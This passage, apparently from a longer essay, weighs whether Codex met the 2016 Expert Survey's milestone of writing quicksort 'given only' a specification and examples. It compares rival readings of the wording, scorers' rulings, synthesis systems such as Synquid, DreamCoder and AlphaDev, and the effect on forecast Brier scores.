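FrontierCode tasks are much harder than the Python milestone, so a model can fail many of them and still write quicksort without difficulty. Quicksort is one function of about seven lines, with a complete definition of success and no surrounding code to break. A FrontierCode task starts with a report of a problem in a large project. The agent has to work out which files matter, fix the cause without breaking anything else, and match the coding habits of the project's developers without being able to ask them questions.

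## Does a model trained on published quicksort code meet the condition?

OpenAI trained Codex on public code, which almost certainly included many copies of quicksort. The survey asked about a system "given only" a specification and some examples. Whether Codex met the Python milestone therefore depends mainly on whether "given only" also restricts what a system learned beforehand. The wording of the survey's other items slightly favours that reading, in which case Codex didn't meet the milestone.

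### The prompt reading and the training reading

Patrick Levermore of the research organization Rethink Priorities marked the Python item as met in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. He took "given" to mean what people show the system after training, when they set it the task. If the survey team had wanted to limit training, he argued, they would have written "trained only on". He compared this to the survey's StarCraft item, which asks for a system that beats the best players "given a video of the screen". He thought such a system could learn from other material as long as it used only the video while playing. On this reading, it doesn't matter what Codex was trained on. Levermore was unsure, though, and said he could be convinced otherwise.

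Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts said he strongly felt that large language models don't count for the survey's two sorting milestones, the Python item and the one about learning to sort long lists. This objection is the training reading. As Levermore describes it, Codex had been given more than a specification and examples because it had learned from existing quicksort programs. Stein-Perlman works for the group behind the survey, but he was not one of the five people who ran it in 2016, so his view doesn't settle what they meant.

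Levermore and Stein-Perlman eventually agreed about the long lists, with Stein-Perlman deferring to Levermore. Levermore's evidence was a sorting program, not a language model, that handled up to a billion numbers and ran 3.38 times as fast as the standard C++ sort. The ruling was generous, because the item requires a system to learn sorting "without being given the form of the solution", whereas researchers designed this program's method themselves and used a trained model to predict roughly where each number belongs.

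### How other scorers treated the item

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), dates the Python item to 2021. He mentions three judges and says they all agreed about poker, but he doesn't explain the Python date, and he calls the grading "hard and subjective". He chose that date knowing about Stein-Perlman's objection. His judges also ruled that ChatGPT met five other milestones. The forecasts he quotes for those five match, in order, the survey items about long lists, three kinds of factual question, and explaining a game-playing program's moves. If that match is right, the judges accepted a language model for both milestones where Stein-Perlman rejected one.

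Lecture slides from Wellesley College (2023) also give 2021 as the "actual date", beside an "expert guess" of 2036. The median respondent gave a 90% chance of success by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2026, so the slides make the forecast look much less accurate than it was.

Zhang and colleagues didn't list Python among the milestones achieved by January 2022, but this probably wasn't a judgment against Codex. Their discussion of progress in language cites three general language models, BERT, GPT-3 and Gopher, and doesn't mention Codex. They also write that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested recent language models on the survey's specific tasks. That was true of the Python task too, since the published tests of Codex and Copilot didn't use the survey's specification and examples. An explicit ruling would have carried some weight, because Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who worked on this paper,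 were also on the 2016 team.

### Evidence from the survey's other items

The best available evidence about the meaning of "given only" is how the same team used similar words elsewhere. AI Impacts published the full text of all 32 items, and several of them limit what a system may use:

| Item | Wording | What the words limit |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | "given a video of the screen" | What the system sees while playing |
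| Lego | "given the pieces and instructions" | What the system has while building |
| Go | "training only on as many games" as top players have played | Training |
| Subtitles | "given only unlimited films with subtitles in the new language" | Training in the new language |
| Long lists | "without being given the form of the solution" | Training |
| Python | "given only" a specification and examples | Disputed |

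Levermore's StarCraft comparison is a fair one, and the Lego item supports it. Both items use "given" for the materials at hand during the task. Neither includes "only", however, and that is the word that causes the trouble in the Python item. (The comparison is also hard to check in the paper by Grace and colleagues, where the StarCraft sentence breaks off after "at least 50" and loses the words about the video, probably because of a formatting error with the percent sign.)

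The Go item is better support for the prompt reading, because it shows that the survey team could limit training in plain words when they wanted to. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also revised the Atari item to require that a system learn the games "without human demonstrations", but they added no such limit to the Python item.

The subtitles item favours reading "given only" as a limit on training. It describes a system that learns from films to translate speech in a new language. The films are its training material, so "given only" has to cover training. The item also includes the assumption that the system has training data for other languages, which would be unnecessary if "given only" left training unrestricted.

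In a similar case, the 2016 item on recognizing a new object described a system that could "see only one labeled image" of it, and Zhang and colleagues changed this to "given only one labeled image" in the 2019 survey. The item makes no sense if the system can study thousands of pictures of the object in advance. As with the subtitles, the item allows training on other objects.

The item on long lists may be the most telling, because it immediately precedes the Python item. It contrasts the required system with Neural Programmer-Interpreters, which learned to sort from detailed records of a program's steps. The survey team objected that these records "contain a lot of information about the form of the solution". The network received that information during training, not while sorting. A respondent who read the two items in order would have seen "given" used for training data and then, a few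 lines later, "given only".

None of this is conclusive. The survey's prepositions and participles may not have been chosen with a future dispute in mind. Each respondent also saw only four of the 32 items, so most people who answered the Python question never saw the one about long lists and had to interpret "given only" by itself. For a machine learning researcher in 2016, examples were usually what a system trained on, and putting a worked example in a general-purpose model's prompt was not yet normal practice. A specialist in program synthesis, however, would have been used to systems that take a specification and examples as input at the time of the task.

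### Problems with both readings when taken literally

If training is completely unrestricted, the milestone is too easy. A programmer in 2016 could have stored fifty textbook algorithms in Python and written a short program to run each one on the example lists. The program would print whichever algorithm met the specification and followed the same steps as the examples. For quicksort, it would print concise, efficient, readable code every time. Respondents who gave the milestone a 50% chance of being reached within ten years can't have been forecasting a program like this.

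A defender of the prompt reading can reply that the item covers "simple algorithms like quicksort", and a stored collection fails on the first algorithm it doesn't contain. The reply works, but it means that writing quicksort is no longer enough. A scorer also needs to know whether Codex could write simple algorithms it had not seen. The evidence is mixed. Codex solved a fair number of newly written test problems, so it did more than look up stored programs, but it struggled with descriptions that had several steps.

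On the prompt reading, there is another problem with counting Codex as meeting the condition. Levermore argued that Codex received the stated information "or less", but in the Copilot tests it received different information, either quicksort's name or a description of its steps. The name is extremely helpful to a model trained on textbook explanations of the algorithm.

The training reading also fails if it is taken literally. A specification of sorted lists and a few worked examples contain no Python, so a system that had learned from nothing else couldn't know how to define a function, and some earlier knowledge has to be allowed. The subtitles item suggests allowing general training but not training on what the system is supposed to work out. For the Python milestone, this would let a model learn from other people's programs as long as none of them was quicksort. This is the most plausible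 interpretation of the milestone, and Codex doesn't meet it.

### Systems that wrote sorting programs without copying them

A few systems have produced sorting programs without learning from human-written ones. Each of them misses at least one of the survey's other demands.

Synquid is a program synthesizer that Nadia Polikarpova, Ivan Kuraj and Armando Solar-Lezama presented in June 2016, the month the survey closed. The user specifies in logic what the program must do, such as return the elements of the input in increasing order. Synquid breaks this specification into requirements for parts of the program, tries combinations of available functions, and uses an automatic logic solver to reject those that can't work. The programs it finds come with a proof that they meet the specification. They included several sorting algorithms, one of which was quicksort.

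Synquid already existed when researchers were putting the milestone ten years away, and it came remarkably close to meeting it. It used no training data, so the dispute over "given only" hardly arises. But for quicksort, the user supplied helper functions that split a list around a pivot and join the sorted parts again. Synquid could write such helpers as separate tasks, but a person had chosen them, and choosing them is a large part of inventing quicksort. Synquid also didn't use worked examples, and its output was in a functional language similar to Haskell. The language is a less serious objection than the helpers, because translating a short program into Python would be routine for a well-funded lab.

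DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, had less help with the structure. It started with a small set of basic operations and a collection of list problems, each defined by example inputs and outputs. It built a library from code that its solutions had in common, which made harder problems easier to solve, and used this library to write a sorting program. The program finds the right number for each position in turn, searching the list again every time, so it is much slower than quicksort on long lists. It is written in a language similar to Lisp, and its library functions have numbers instead of meaningful names. DreamCoder therefore comes closest to the condition in what it was given, but its program is not efficient, readable or written in Python.

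In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev found sorting routines that were faster than the best human versions. It learned by trial and error, adding one low-level processor instruction at a time and receiving rewards for correct and fast programs. Its routine for sorting three numbers used one fewer instruction than the routine then in use, and engineers added its routines to a widely used C++ library. AlphaDev meets the demand for efficiency, but its routines are in assembly language, not readable Python, and sort only a handful of items. A larger sorting program can use them after breaking a long list into short pieces by some other method.

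Researchers could test this more directly by removing quicksort from a language model's training data, training the model on the remaining code, and then showing it the specification and worked examples. Removing quicksort completely would be difficult. Deleting every function called `quicksort` would leave versions under other names and in other languages, along with lecture notes that explain the method in English. It would also leave closely related algorithms such as quickselect, which can find the median by splitting a list around a pivot in the same way. Removing all of these might also remove much of what a student would normally know before learning quicksort.

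It would be cheaper to adjust a finished model until it can no longer produce quicksort, a technique called unlearning. But if the model then wrote quicksort from a specification and examples, the result would be hard to interpret, because a model that can't produce an algorithm when asked for it by name may still retain parts of it. Another option is to test the model on an algorithm invented after its training ended, using a specification and examples in the survey's format. This would test the general ability without removing anything from the model, though the new algorithm may be easier or harder than quicksort, the survey's own example.

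### How "feasible" changes the date

Under the survey's definition, a milestone is "feasible" if a lab could reach it within a year, so on the prompt reading the date is earlier than 2021. The 14 months between collecting Codex's training files and publishing its results suggest that it took about a year to build. If so, the milestone was feasible by around the middle of 2020, and Alexander's date of 2021 is when it was demonstrated.

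Levermore used a stricter rule, counting a milestone only if an AI system had publicly met it by February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey. He compared the results with forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey, and the extra year allowed for the time a lab would need to do the work. He considered his count conservative because the rule still leaves out results that labs kept private and tasks that they could have done but never tried. Angry Birds is a likely example of an untried task, since no large lab seems to have put serious effort into beating people at it. The rule makes no difference to the Python milestone on the prompt reading, because Codex had been public for a year and a half by February 2023.

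Training on published quicksort code matters a great deal if the condition applies to training data. The question is then whether OpenAI or a similar lab could have built a model in 2020 or 2021 that worked out quicksort without having seen it. No lab had a commercial reason to try, since removing useful code from the training data makes a coding assistant worse. A scorer who requires a public demonstration would have to mark the item as unmet in 2023, while one who applies the survey's definition has to estimate whether such a model would have succeeded, based on the strengths and weaknesses of models that had seen quicksort code.

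### The effect on the scorecards

Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been met, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and that the respondents had expected about 9. He also gave their forecasts a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.19 in his first version and 0.21 after he changed his judgments on the milestones for StarCraft and explaining game moves.

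The Python forecast is among those that hurt the score most. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that the survey had asked about, so he treated the Python forecast for 5.5 years as 10%. Since he counted the milestone as met, the squared error was 0.9², or 0.81. If he had counted it as unmet, the error would have been 0.01, and the overall score would have returned to 0.19. The rounding exaggerates the penalty, since a smooth curve through the median answers gives about 21% at 5.5 years, for an error of roughly 0.62.

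Levermore also calculated what the score would have been if every forecast had been 1.2 or 1.5 times earlier or later, and the actual forecasts scored better than all four alternatives. A different ruling on Python wouldn't change that result, because under his rounding the Python forecast stays at 10% in every version and all the scores would fall by the same amount.

Alexander's scorecard for the 2016 survey lists six milestones that arrived earlier than forecast, including Python, and six that arrived later. Excluding Python would leave five early and six late, which is hardly different. Whether training on published quicksort code disqualifies a model matters more to his criticism of the 2022 survey. He names three milestones that respondents still placed in the future after AI had reached them: poker, grouping images of unfamiliar objects, and Python. If such training disqualifies a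 model, respondents were mistaken about only the first two.
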